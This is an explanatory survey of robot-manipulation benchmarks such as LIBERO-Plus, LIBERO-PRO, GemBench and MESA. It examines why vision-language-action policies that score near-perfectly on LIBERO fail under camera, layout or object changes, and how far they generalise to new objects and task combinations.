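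## Why do near-perfect LIBERO scores collapse when the scene changes?

Several VLAs succeed in about 95% or more of ordinary LIBERO episodes, but Fei and colleagues found that a single change can reduce their success rate to below 10%. Part of the reason is that LIBERO's designers built it to answer a different question.

### How a test of forgetting became the standard test for VLAs

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, wanted to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and loses access to the old demonstrations when it moves on. They generated 130 tasks for a simulated arm, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations that people gave by remote control. One of their questions was how much a robot forgets. For task $k$ out of $K$, their measure amounts to

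$$F_k = s_k(k) - \frac{1}{K-k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{K} s_k(j)$$

where $s_k(j)$ is the success rate on task $k$ once the robot has learned the first $j$ tasks. The formula takes success just after learning a task and subtracts the average success after each later one. For this purpose it makes sense to test the robot on its training tasks, because it can only forget what it has learned.

VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each:

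| Suite | What the tasks share | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The robot puts a bowl on a plate | Which of two identical bowls, depending on where it stands |
| Object | The robot puts something in a basket | Which object |
| Goal | The same objects in the same places | What the robot has to do with them |
| Long | Each task takes many steps | Objects, places and goals |

Liu and colleagues set the other 90 tasks aside for pretraining.

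VLA researchers kept LIBERO's tasks and demonstrations but stopped teaching the tasks in sequence. They train a policy on all the demonstrations from one suite, or from all four suites, at once, and then typically run it 50 times on each task. Because the policy no longer learns one task after another, the test doesn't measure forgetting, only how well the policy has learned the demonstrated tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, call LIBERO the de facto standard and say that virtually all recent VLA studies report results on it.

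They also spell out how little differs between training and test. They describe a task as

$$\mathcal{T} = (l, e, G), \qquad e = (\mathcal{W}, \mathcal{O}, R_0)$$

where $l$ is the instruction and $G$ is the check for success. The environment $e$ consists of the visual surroundings $\mathcal{W}$, the objects $\mathcal{O}$ and their starting arrangement $R_0$. In an ordinary LIBERO test, everything except $R_0$ is the same as in training, and $R_0$ differs so slightly that a person can hardly see it. LIBERO is therefore comparable to MAGICAL's Jitter variant, with nothing like the Layout, Colour or Shape variants.

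### What happens when the object moves

LIBERO-PRO changes the parts of this description one at a time. Object changes alter the objects' colour, texture or size, position changes rearrange them, and environment changes replace the background or lighting. Instruction changes reword the request, while task changes require a different target or action. All but the task changes can also be combined.

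Zhou and colleagues tested π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, the model OpenVLA-OFT is based on. Success rates fell most when positions or tasks changed, often to almost zero. On the Goal suite with new positions, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. This difference could not be predicted from their scores on the ordinary suites.

In a separate test, the object was moved progressively further from its usual place. OpenVLA's and π0's success rates dropped to zero once it was more than 0.2 units away. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4 units, then also fell to zero. Robot simulators normally measure in metres, so 0.2 units is probably 20 centimetres. That is a long way on a tabletop, so these results do not show that a small shift is enough to make the policies fail. But a person who had learned to pick up a bottle would have no trouble with either distance.

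The arm's movements are more informative than the zero scores. Zhou and colleagues report that the arm moved towards the object's position in training, even when the object had been moved only slightly. They also changed the task "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" in two ways. When they removed the bottle, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup.

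Neither test has a right answer. The demonstrations never show the robot declining a task, so even a policy that understood the instruction might do something odd when the bottle is missing. But a policy that searched for the bottle would have no particular reason to reach for its old position. These observations are qualitative, so it is unclear how often policies behave this way.

### Seven factors, one at a time

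In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues vary seven factors, a wider range of changes and most of them less drastic than removing the target. They move the main camera up to twice as far away, swing it around the scene or turn it by 2 to 10 degrees. They change the arm's starting joint angles and the colour and direction of the light, choose backgrounds from 950 textures, and add blur or fog to the images. They also add distractors or move the target, and use a language model to rewrite the instruction.

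They tested ten policies, some of which are versions of the same model. The table shows success rates in percent for six of them and omits the results for the rewritten instructions.

| Policy | No change | Camera | Arm's start | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
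| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

The OpenVLA-OFT figures differ somewhat from those in the experiment with pairs of changes, which apparently used a narrower selection of each kind of change.

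Averaged over all ten policies, a new camera position lowers success by 62 percentage points and a new starting pose by 60. Image noise lowers it by 40 points, changes in lighting and layout by about 30 each, and a new background by 23.

The camera result doesn't fit the simple rule that imitators cope with changes of appearance and fail when they have to act differently, because moving only the camera leaves the correct motion the same. Performance may depend instead on how much of the image changes. A new tablecloth leaves every edge and object where it was in the picture, but a new viewpoint moves all of them.

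A new starting pose requires a different motion. Fei and colleagues attribute the drop to the policies' poor representation of how the arm moves. A simpler explanation is that LIBERO's demonstrations nearly always start from the same pose, so the policies have few examples of starting from any other.

### Distractors, moved targets and the wrist camera

The layout column averages two different changes: adding distractors and moving the target. Fei and colleagues separated them and found that added distractors barely affected several policies, including π0 and π0-FAST, but that moving the target lowered success sharply. This fits LIBERO-PRO's results. If a policy reaches for a fixed place, extra objects elsewhere on the table make little difference, so its robustness to distractors is not good evidence that it recognises the target.

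π0 still succeeded in 70.4% of all the layout tasks, whereas it never succeeded with new positions on LIBERO-PRO's Goal suite. The distractor tasks raise the first figure. The moves in LIBERO-Plus are probably also smaller, since they have to preserve relations between objects, such as which bowl is next to the cookie box.

OpenVLA-OFT's ordinary LIBERO score barely reflects how much the model depends on the robot's wrist camera. Removing the camera lowers that score by only 1.8 points, but it cuts success under new camera positions from 59.7% to 16.8% and makes image noise and lighting changes more harmful.

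The main reason is that LIBERO-Plus moves only the outside camera. The wrist camera travels with the hand, so its close-up view of an object looks much as it did in training. To see how much the policies rely on the wrist camera, Fei and colleagues replaced the outside camera's images with black frames. Three policies still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

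But a wrist camera is not enough by itself. π0 and π0-FAST both take images from more than one camera and have similar designs, except that π0-FAST encodes its actions as compressed tokens. Yet with a new camera position, π0 succeeded in 15.8% of attempts and π0-FAST in 66.4%. Fei and colleagues say both were trained on varied data, so that cannot explain the difference between them.

### What the difficulty levels mean

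Fei and colleagues started with 14,000 candidate tasks, removed those that all or most of their models solved, and balanced the kinds of change within each factor, leaving 10,030 tasks in the finished benchmark. This made the test slightly harder for the models they had used. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 59.7% to 56.4% with new camera positions and from 37.2% to 31.9% with new starting poses. The filtering did not use later policies, so a small part of their lead over the 2025 models may be due to the filtering.

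The benchmark also sorts its tasks into five levels of difficulty, according to how many of four models (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA) solved them. All four solved the tasks at level 1, and none solved those at level 5. The levels therefore reflect what was hard for these models in 2025 rather than how far the camera moved or how thick the fog was.

Chance also affects which tasks count as the hardest, because the standard protocol allows one attempt per task. If each of the four models had an independent 50% chance of completing a task, all four would fail with probability $0.5^4$, or about 6%, and the task would be placed in level 5. Some level 5 tasks are therefore probably not very hard.

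### Zero-shot scores at the end of 2026

Researchers now often report LIBERO-Plus scores for new policies trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, which include none of the benchmark's changes. *LoopVLA* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives such scores for π0.5. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a policy that can use up to 30 seconds of past video. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowMem, which stores pieces of its internal computation from successful runs and reuses them. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) adds a form of world modelling to a VLA. The last column covers all 10,030 tasks, including those with rewritten instructions.

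| Policy | Camera | Arm's start | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| π0.5 | 53.0 | 50.3 | 83.1 | 77.3 | 53.2 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| SimpleMemVLA | 76.9 | 68.4 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 74.2 | 78.0 | 78.4 |
| FlowMem | 88.4 | 36.6 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 88.3 | 71.2 | 77.3 |
| PLaW-VLA | 41.5 | 73.5 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 55.2 | 89.9 | 72.7 |

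*RoboSeed* (2026) reports the highest total among these recent papers, 80.0%, for a policy called ABot-M0. It succeeds in 96.8% of ordinary LIBERO episodes, so its gap is about 17 points, compared with 27.5 for OpenVLA-OFT.

The best scores have risen for every factor in the table. Among policies not trained on the changes, the best score rose from 65.1% in the original paper to 88.4% for new camera positions, from 46.2% to 73.5% for new starting poses, and from 74.2% to 89.9% for new layouts. New lighting and backgrounds now barely lower the best policies' scores.

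However, these records belong to different policies. FlowMem copes very well with a moved camera but succeeds in only 36.6% of tasks with a new starting pose, little better than OpenVLA-OFT. PLaW-VLA has the opposite problem. SimpleMemVLA is more balanced, but it still fails in almost a quarter of the tasks with a moved camera and almost a third of those with a new starting pose. ABot-M0 has the same two weaknesses, with success rates of 65.7% and 60.8% respectively. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 96.9% success with new lighting but 53.8% with new starting poses. Current policies most often do badly when the arm's starting pose changes.

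Even new lighting isn't easy for every policy. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 77.2% with new camera positions and 68.4% with new starting poses, but only 53.5% with new lighting and 55.6% with new backgrounds. The paper's explanation is that the policy relies on geometry and motion but has overfitted to the colours and brightness of its training images. As in THE COLOSSEUM, the changes that are hard vary by policy.

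The success rate of Yin and colleagues' policy falls from 90.5% at level 1 to 56.3% at level 5, which consists of tasks that all four of the 2025 models failed. Its success also varies with the kind of image noise, from 87.8% with motion blur to 60.7% with fog, and only 39% in the thickest fog.

### Why totals from different papers are hard to compare

For the six LIBERO-Plus factors that aren't about language, the official instruction ends with a tag that names the change, such as "table 1". Yin and colleagues passed these instructions to their policy with the tags included. The policy had never seen such a tag, so a test of a new background is also a slight test of language.

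The tags must have little effect on their policy, since it scores 97.5% on ordinary LIBERO, 96.4% with new lighting and 96.8% with new backgrounds. They would not affect a policy that ignores its instruction either. But a policy that is sensitive to the wording of its instruction could lose points under "lighting" because of the tags rather than the light.

Scores for the same model also vary between papers. MemoryVLA, an earlier policy, scores 70.2% overall in the comparison by Yin and colleagues but 55.0% in the FlowMem paper. With new camera positions, it scores 42.7% and 10.3%, respectively. These differences probably come from how the model was trained or run, and they are bigger than the improvement that most new policies claim over older ones.

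*ΔWAM* (2026) reports a total of 87.8%, and 96.2% with new starting poses, which would be well ahead of every policy in the table. But it also reports 85.7% for π0.5, which Shen and colleagues measured at 65.0%. The paper describes fine-tuning on "the official demonstrations", which might include the varied demonstrations that LIBERO-Plus offers for training. Until this is clear, its scores should not be ranked alongside the zero-shot ones. Even by the paper's own figures, ΔWAM succeeds in only 60.9% of tasks with a moved camera.

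Sample size is a smaller problem. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tests its policies on 1,506 tasks, a random 15% of the benchmark. If a policy's true success rate is about 75%, chance alone can shift a result from that many attempts by about 2 points either way. On the full benchmark the margin is less than 1 point, so the 1.1-point difference between SimpleMemVLA and FlowMem is barely distinguishable from chance.

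### Have the policies memorised LIBERO?

In LIBERO-Plus, moving the camera is the most harmful change on average, and policies that receive only black frames almost never succeed. A robot that replayed stored motions whatever it saw would succeed just as often under either change. Zhou and colleagues conclude that scores above 90% on LIBERO largely reflect rote memorisation, but this can't be right if it means that the policies replay motions in this way.

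A more plausible explanation is that many of these policies use the image mainly to recognise a familiar scene, then produce the motion that went with it in training. Such a policy could tolerate a new tablecloth or a few extra objects, because the scene still looks familiar, but it would fail when the whole view shifts. If the scene looked familiar but the bottle had moved, the policy would reach for the bottle's old position, as the arm did in LIBERO-PRO. The cup-grasping robot in the study by He and colleagues did something similar.

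Zhou and colleagues also make the milder claim that high scores may largely come from interpolating within a narrow range around the training data. This fits the evidence better than rote recall, since the policies handle the tiny shifts that occur even in ordinary LIBERO episodes.

It also allows for differences between policies. π0.5 kept some success at distances where π0 had none, so it must use the object's actual position to some extent. PLaW-VLA succeeds in 89.9% of layout tasks. Even if half of these only added distractors and it solved all of those, it would have to solve about 80% of the tasks with moved targets to reach that average. So it can probably follow a target over the distances in LIBERO-Plus, though nobody seems to have tested it at the larger distances in LIBERO-PRO.

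Jiang and colleagues' small model scored nearly perfectly on ordinary LIBERO, which suggests that the score cannot distinguish a policy of this kind from one that only recognises scenes.

### Is the training data to blame?

Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, who introduce a newer benchmark for robot arms in *MESA*, criticize LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus for keeping LIBERO's original training data, which they describe as "geared towards overfitting". They argue that, as a result, most of the best policies have very low success rates on both benchmarks, so the scores give little indication of which policy is better.

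The point about the data is strong. The bottle is in nearly the same place in all 50 demonstrations, so the recordings are as ambiguous as those of the salamander's tank, and a method that learns to aim for the place instead of the bottle is still consistent with them. The same method might have learned the right rule from more varied demonstrations, and Fei and colleagues did get far better results with moved cameras after adding varied views to the training data.

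The claim about low success rates was fair for parts of LIBERO-PRO, where OpenVLA and π0 both score zero and so can't be ranked. It is out of date for LIBERO-Plus, where total scores now range from 15.6% for OpenVLA to 80.0% for ABot-M0, and scores for individual factors differ even more. This spread makes it easier to tell policies apart than on ordinary LIBERO, where Wilcox and colleagues themselves note that the best policies exceed 98%.

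The causes of the differences are harder to identify. All the zero-shot policies learn LIBERO's tasks from the same demonstrations, so their different scores must come from something else. That could be a better learning method, but also a second camera or pretraining data with more varied viewpoints. A comparison is more informative when only one thing differs. For example, Shi, Zhao and colleagues compared FlowMem with LaST0, the model it builds on, and found that FlowMem's total score was 77.3%, up from 73.2% for LaST0. Most comparisons between papers are much less controlled.

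Whether narrow training data is a flaw also depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. A researcher who wants to know how well a learning method can generalise should give it demonstrations from which it can learn the right rule. But the owner of a domestic robot may well record 50 demonstrations in one kitchen, with the bottle always on the same shelf, and she needs to know what the robot will do when somebody puts the bottle back in the wrong place.

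## Can imitators carry out new instructions, handle new objects and combine known skills?

Someone who has shown a robot how to put a bottle in a basket may then ask it to put a pear in the basket, or the bottle in a drawer, without having demonstrated either task. Several benchmarks test policies on requests like these. Success rates range from 0% to 100%, partly because the definition of "unseen" varies between benchmarks.

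### What "unseen" can mean

Many of these benchmarks generate tasks from templates such as "put X in Y". The tasks from this template form a grid, with a row for each object and a column for each container. If the designers record demonstrations for every cell except apple and drawer, they can test a new combination, because the policy was trained on apples and on drawers but never on the two together. If they leave out the whole apple row, the apple becomes a new object. If they add a template only for testing, such as "pour X into Y", they test a new skill.

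| What is new | In the demonstrations | At test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Put the apple in the drawer" | "The apple belongs in the drawer, please" |
| Object instance | One apple | A differently shaped apple |
| Object category | Apples and pears | A kiwi |
| Combination | Apple in basket, pear in drawer | Apple in drawer |
| Sequence | Apple in basket, pear in basket | Apple and pear in basket |
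| Skill | Putting and opening | Pouring |

Following an instruction with new wording requires only a better understanding of language. To handle a new object, such as a kiwi, the policy must recognise it and perhaps grip it differently. A new skill, such as pouring, requires a movement that is in none of the demonstrations.

### CALVIN: familiar instructions at an unfamiliar desk

CALVIN, which Mees and colleagues published in 2022, changes the surroundings but keeps the same 34 tasks, such as opening a drawer. It has four simulated desks, each with a drawer, a sliding door, a few controls for lights and some coloured blocks. The desks differ in their textures and in the positions of the fixed parts. In the hardest split, a policy is trained at three desks and tested at the fourth.

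The robot gets five instructions in a row and has to start each one from wherever the last one left the arm and the blocks. The chain ends at the first failure, and the score is the average number of instructions completed. If a policy completed each instruction with the same probability $p$, whatever had happened before, its score would be

$$L = p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5$$

With $p = 0.9$ this is about 3.7 out of 5, and the policy would finish the whole chain 59% of the time. In practice $p$ is likely to fall as the chain goes on, because small errors leave the scene in odd states.

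Wilcox and colleagues credit CALVIN with pioneering the evaluation of long chains of instructions but point out that it has few kinds of object. A high score shows that a policy can find the drawer at a new desk and continue through a chain of instructions, but not that it could do a task outside the benchmark's 34.

### VIMA-Bench: four grades of novelty

*VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced VIMA-Bench, which tests policies at four levels of novelty. A simulated arm with a suction cup or a spatula works on a tabletop, following instructions that mix words and pictures, such as "put this into that" with pictures in place of "this" and "that". Policies learn 13 of the 17 tasks by behavioural cloning, from 50,000 scripted demonstrations per task. The other four tasks appear only at the highest level of novelty.

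The table gives success rates for two policies with 200 million parameters. VIMA first uses a detector to divide each image into objects. VIMA-Gato, which the researchers adapted from an earlier model called Gato, divides each image into square patches.

| Level | What is new at test | VIMA | VIMA-Gato |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the positions of objects | 81.5% | 58.0% |
| 2 | Combinations of familiar shapes and textures | 81.5% | 53.1% |
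| 3 | Shapes and textures | 78.7% | 46.0% |
| 4 | The task itself | 48.6% | 16.8% |

Jiang, Gupta and colleagues call each level strictly harder than the one before, but VIMA does equally well at the first two and hardly worse at the third. This is less surprising given that the instructions include pictures of the objects. When VIMA has to pick up an unfamiliar object, it only has to find the thing on the table that matches the picture, and doesn't need to know what it is called. A robot that hears the word "kiwi" and has never handled one has no picture to match.

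VIMA's 48.6% on new tasks is an average of two near-perfect scores and two zeros:

| Held-out task | Closest training task | VIMA on the training task | VIMA on the held-out task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an invented noun and an invented adjective together | Use one of them at a time | 100% | 100% |
| Put everything with the container's texture into it | The same, for shape | 97% | 94.5% |
| Move an object through a series of positions shown in pictures | Stack objects in an order shown in pictures | 77% | 0% |
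| Sweep objects into an area without touching a line | The same, without going past a line | 93% | 0% |

In the first two tasks, the robot has to work out which object the instruction refers to, then pick it up and put it down as usual. In the sweeping task, a push that was acceptable in training can break the new rule, so the robot has to push differently. The researchers trained seven sizes of VIMA, from 2 million to 200 million parameters, and all seven scored 0% on both failed tasks.

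VIMA's failure on the picture-following task is more puzzling, because it could rearrange a table to match a single picture in 100% of attempts, and following a series of pictures amounts to doing this several times. It could make the necessary movements but apparently did not combine them into a sequence.

### GemBench: a new lid or a new drawer

In *Towards Generalizable Vision-Language Robotic Manipulation*, Garcia, Chen and Schmid (2024) objected that VIMA-Bench involves only simple movements. Their benchmark, GemBench, uses a gripper and seven kinds of action, including screwing, opening and closing. Policies learn 16 tasks in 31 variations, with 100 demonstrations per variation, and are tested on 92 variations in four levels.

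Level 1 repeats the training tasks with objects in new positions. Level 2 introduces new rigid objects and new combinations of object and colour. For example, the demonstrations include a yellow button and a rose-coloured light bulb, and the test includes a rose-coloured button. Level 3 uses objects with moving parts. A policy that has learned to open the bottom drawer and close a laptop must open the middle drawer and close a grill. Level 4 combines several learned actions, such as opening a drawer and putting three objects in it in a given order.

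The table shows success rates for RVT-2, two policies by Garcia and colleagues, and BridgeVLA++, which Li, Zhu and colleagues tested in 2026.

| Level | RVT-2 | 3D-LOTUS | 3D-LOTUS++ | BridgeVLA++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: new positions | 89.1% | 94.3% | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| 2: new rigid objects | 51.0% | 49.9% | 64.5% | 68.9% |
| 3: new objects with moving parts | 36.0% | 38.1% | 41.5% | 38.5% |
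| 4: long tasks | 0.0% | 0.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% |

3D-LOTUS is a single network that maps the instruction and a 3D view of the scene directly to an action. In 3D-LOTUS++, a language model writes a plan, a vision-language model finds the objects, and a version of 3D-LOTUS makes the movements. 3D-LOTUS++ does better than 3D-LOTUS on new objects but worse on familiar ones, because the vision-language model confuses things like tuna cans and soup cans.

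The division also lets researchers see which part fails. Garcia and colleagues gave 3D-LOTUS++ the correct plan and the correct object, so that it only had to move. Success rose from 64.5% to 80.1% at Level 2, from 41.5% to 47.8% at Level 3, and from 17.4% to 31.5% at Level 4. So for a new rigid object, much of the difficulty is in finding it. For a new drawer or lid, the policy fails more than half the time even with the correct plan and object. The researchers attribute this to the part that controls movement, which performs poorly when the arm starts from a position far from those in training.

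In a test on a real arm, the training data covered seven task variations, such as putting a strawberry or a peach in a box, with 20 demonstrations each. 3D-LOTUS succeeded in 81% of attempts at these variations but in none of 70 attempts at new ones, such as putting a lemon in the box. 3D-LOTUS++ succeeded in 79% of attempts at the new variations. Putting a lemon in a box takes much the same movement as putting a peach in one, so 3D-LOTUS probably had a usable movement but could not connect it to the new word and object.

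### VLABench: new categories and indirect requests

*VLABench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) has 100 kinds of task and more than 2,000 objects. An object counts as unseen only if its whole category is missing from training. In the fruit task, the demonstrations show apples, bananas, pears and oranges, and the test uses kiwis, mangos, strawberries and lemons.

Because few policies finish its tasks, VLABench gives partial credit:

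$$\text{PS} = 0.2 \times \frac{n_{\text{correct}}}{N} + 0.8 \times \frac{m_{\text{done}}}{M}$$

Here $n_{\text{correct}}$ is how many of the $N$ relevant objects and containers the policy chose correctly, and $m_{\text{done}}$ is how many of the $M$ steps it completed. A policy that chooses the right fruit and the right plate but completes only one of two steps scores 0.6.

Even so, the scores were low. RDT-1B, a large pretrained policy, averaged 15.4 out of 100 with familiar categories and 9.1 with new ones, while OpenVLA averaged 11.7 and 7.9. On new tasks similar to the training tasks, both scored about 4. Both models date from 2024, and scores this close to zero leave little room to measure a drop.

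VLABench also tests requests that only imply what the robot should do, such as a remark in conversation from which it has to infer that somebody wants a cold cola. Five of the tasks have scores for both new categories and indirect requests, which allows a fair comparison:

| Policy, average over five tasks | Familiar objects, direct request | New categories | Indirect request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
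| RDT-1B | 14.2 | 9.0 | 4.3 |

The indirect requests lowered scores more than the new objects did, although they require no new movement. Rewording an instruction can therefore be a harder test than introducing a new object, depending on whether the new sentence still names the object and the action.

### AGNOSTOS: are entirely new tasks possible?

*Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025) introduced AGNOSTOS to test policies on entire tasks they were not trained on. Policies learn 18 RLBench tasks from 200 demonstrations per task, then attempt 23 other tasks. The 13 tasks at Level 1 share some objects or motions with the training tasks, while the 10 at Level 2 are supposed to share neither. *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, describes Level 1 as a test of recombining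 familiar elements.

By this standard, most earlier benchmarks contain few new tasks. The AGNOSTOS paper counts none in CALVIN or THE COLOSSEUM, four in VIMA-Bench and 15 in GemBench, all at Level 1.

The best method in the paper, X-ICM, succeeded in 30.1% of attempts. It writes out 18 demonstrations of other tasks as text, with the coordinates of the objects and the gripper, and asks a large language model to continue the pattern for the new task, instead of training a policy in the usual way. The comparison with VLAs is uneven because X-ICM received the true positions of the objects from the simulator in the simulated tests, while the VLAs had to find the objects in camera images.

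Success rates varied widely between tasks. π0 averaged about 22% at Level 1, with 85.3% on a task with a fridge and 64.0% on one with a seat, but at most 1.3% on five of the 13 tasks. RVT averaged 11.3% at Level 2, with 89.3% on a task with a USB stick and an average of only 2.7% on the other nine. Several other policies also did well on the USB stick task and badly on the rest.

RVT had trained only on the 18 RLBench tasks, so the most likely explanation is that a movement from one of them happens to work on the USB stick. AGNOSTOS classifies tasks by the kinds of object and action, and tasks with different labels can still require similar movements.

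### How MESA builds its tasks

MESA, by Wilcox and colleagues, has 806 tasks for one simulated robot arm. Most involve placing objects or opening and closing containers. Wilcox and colleagues first used a language model to determine which objects belong in which containers, so that they could exclude requests such as putting a wine bottle in a bowl.

People recorded 1,125 demonstrations of 80 tasks, and a program turned these into 100 demonstrations for each of the 806. The program builds on an older method called MimicGen. Let $T_o(t)$ be the object's position and orientation at time $t$ in the original recording, and $T_e(t)$ those of the robot's hand. The program computes the hand's pose relative to the object and applies it to the object's new pose $\tilde T_o$:

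$$T_{\text{rel}}(t) = T_o(t)^{-1}\, T_e(t), \qquad \tilde T_e(t) = \tilde T_o(t)\, T_{\text{rel}}(t)$$

If the hand came down on an apple from directly above, it will do the same when the apple is in its new place. The program can also join pieces of different recordings. To make a demonstration of putting an apple on a plate, it might combine the grasp from a recording of an apple going into a drawer with the placement from a recording of a banana going onto a plate.

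Policies train on 70 of the tasks, a set called MESA-70, and then face five test suites:

- MESA-70 repeats the training tasks, with new positions and new distractors.
- MESA-Spatial puts three familiar objects in a part of the table where they never started in training.
- MESA-Instance uses new versions of familiar objects, such as another fish.
- MESA-Composite has 20 new tasks made up of familiar steps.
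- MESA-Category has 20 tasks with new kinds of object, such as a radish or a thermos.

### What seven methods achieved on MESA

Wilcox and colleagues trained a diffusion policy from scratch and six methods built on vision-language models. Four of the six, π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.6, are pretrained vision-language-action models. PG-FM has the same design as π0 but was not pretrained on robot data. PG-Bin uses the same vision-language model as PG-FM but converts every action into text-like tokens. The table gives success rates in percent.

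| Method | MESA-70 | Spatial | Instance | Composite | Category | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.8 | 68.6 | 55.4 | 46.7 | 26.4 | 52.0 |
| π0-FAST | 46.5 | 53.6 | 39.1 | 28.9 | 8.4 | 35.3 |
| π0 | 43.1 | 42.2 | 34.0 | 27.5 | 11.6 | 31.7 |
| PG-FM | 30.7 | 35.0 | 22.7 | 17.7 | 7.7 | 22.8 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 25.0 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 15.0 | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Diffusion policy | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
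| PG-Bin | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The best method, π0.5, averages 52.0%, and the order of the methods largely agrees with a ranking from real robots. The diffusion policy scores 1.1%, but not because of a bug, since the same code scored 90.7% on a set of 90 LIBERO tasks. In a separate test on one MESA task, the diffusion policy succeeded in 46% of attempts after 1,000 demonstrations and 12% after 100. When it was also trained on nine other tasks, it never succeeded.

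π0's advantage over PG-FM shows the value of earlier training on robot data. Wilcox and colleagues describe it as a consistent 10 to 12 points, but their own results show 12.4 points on MESA-70, 7.2 on MESA-Spatial and only 3.9 on MESA-Category. Experience with other robots seems to add fewer points when the object itself is unfamiliar.

Moving objects to a new region lowers π0.5's success rate from 73.0% to 68.6% on the same ten tasks, a drop of 4.4 points. The drop is 22.4 points for π0 and 22.8 for GR00T-N1.6. New versions of familiar objects lower the success rate by 10.2 points for π0.5 and 10.4 for π0. Comparing the columns requires care because the suites contain different tasks. For example, π0.5's 68.6% with objects in new places is higher than the 62.8% it scores on a different set of tasks with objects in familiar places.

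These drops are far smaller than π0's collapse on LIBERO-PRO's new positions, perhaps partly because MESA restricts only three objects to part of the table during training. Other objects can start anywhere, so the policy has already been trained to reach into the region where the tomato appears only at test time. In that sense, MESA-Spatial tests a new combination of a familiar object and a familiar place.

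### New pairs are easy, new sequences are not

MESA-Composite mixes two very different tests. Twelve of its tasks pair a familiar object with a familiar destination in a familiar kind of task, such as putting an apple on a plate. The other eight are longer than anything in training. Four of these involve two objects, and four require the robot to open a container, put something in and close it again. The paper's results for individual tasks give these averages:

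| Method | Training tasks | 12 new pairs | 8 new sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-FM | 30.7% | 29.3% | 0.3% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 25.0% | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| π0 | 43.1% | 43.8% | 3.0% |
| π0-FAST | 46.5% | 45.3% | 4.3% |
| π0.5 | 62.8% | 65.3% | 18.8% |

All five methods do about as well on the new pairs as on the training tasks. The new pairs include slightly more simple tasks, but this makes little difference. In tasks where the robot places one object without opening or closing anything, π0.5 succeeds in 71.0% of attempts with familiar pairs and 69.5% with new ones. In the demonstrations, the apple only goes onto a tray, but π0.5 puts it on a plate in 84% of attempts.

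The whole drop on MESA-Composite comes from the eight new sequences. The clearest case is "put the fish and garlic in the pan", which no method ever completes. Putting each one in the pan is a separate training task, and π0.5 succeeds in 72% of attempts with the fish and 78% with the garlic. If success on one did not affect success on the other, it would do both in about $0.72 \times 0.78 = 56\%$ of attempts. On the other three tasks with two objects, π0.5 succeeds in 2%, 4% and 12% of attempts.

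It does better at opening, filling and closing a container, with 40% to 46% on three of the four tasks and 2% on the fourth, which involves a microwave. It may do better because some training tasks start with an open drawer and end with the robot closing it, so a policy that sees a carrot in an open drawer, halfway through the task, has a demonstrated next step. But every demonstration of the fish task ends with the fish in the pan, so a policy that has learned to stop there needs to remember, or work out from the instruction, that the garlic is still missing. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by adding a few demonstrations with two objects to the training data, leaving out the pairs used in the test.

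### What goes wrong with new kinds of object

π0.5's success falls to 26.4% on MESA-Category, although the robot only has to put things in familiar sorts of places. The results range from 74% for putting a strawberry in a bowl to 4% for putting a thermos in a cabinet. Sometimes the destination is the unfamiliar part. Potatoes appear in the training tasks but baking sheets do not, and π0.5 puts the potato on the baking sheet in 42% of attempts.

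Part of the problem is recognition, since the policies complete the wrong task more often with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones. Grip may also contribute, because a thermos and a strawberry need to be held differently. The two causes are hard to separate because MESA, unlike GemBench, has no condition that identifies the target object for the policy.

GR00T-N1.6 scores 14.1% on this suite, against 11.6% for π0, despite doing much worse on the training tasks. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that GR00T-N1.6's vision-language model retains its existing knowledge of objects because it stays frozen during training.

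### Does a new task need a new movement?

MESA's data program suggests a practical test. If one can make a working demonstration of a task by shifting and joining pieces of existing recordings, the task needs no new movement. Most of the "new tasks" in these benchmarks would probably pass:

| Test | Example | Is the movement new? |
|---|---|---|
| CALVIN, fourth desk | Opening a drawer in a new position | No |
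| VIMA-Bench, Level 4 | Matching textures | No |
| VIMA-Bench, Level 4 | Sweeping without touching a line | Partly: a known push on a new path |
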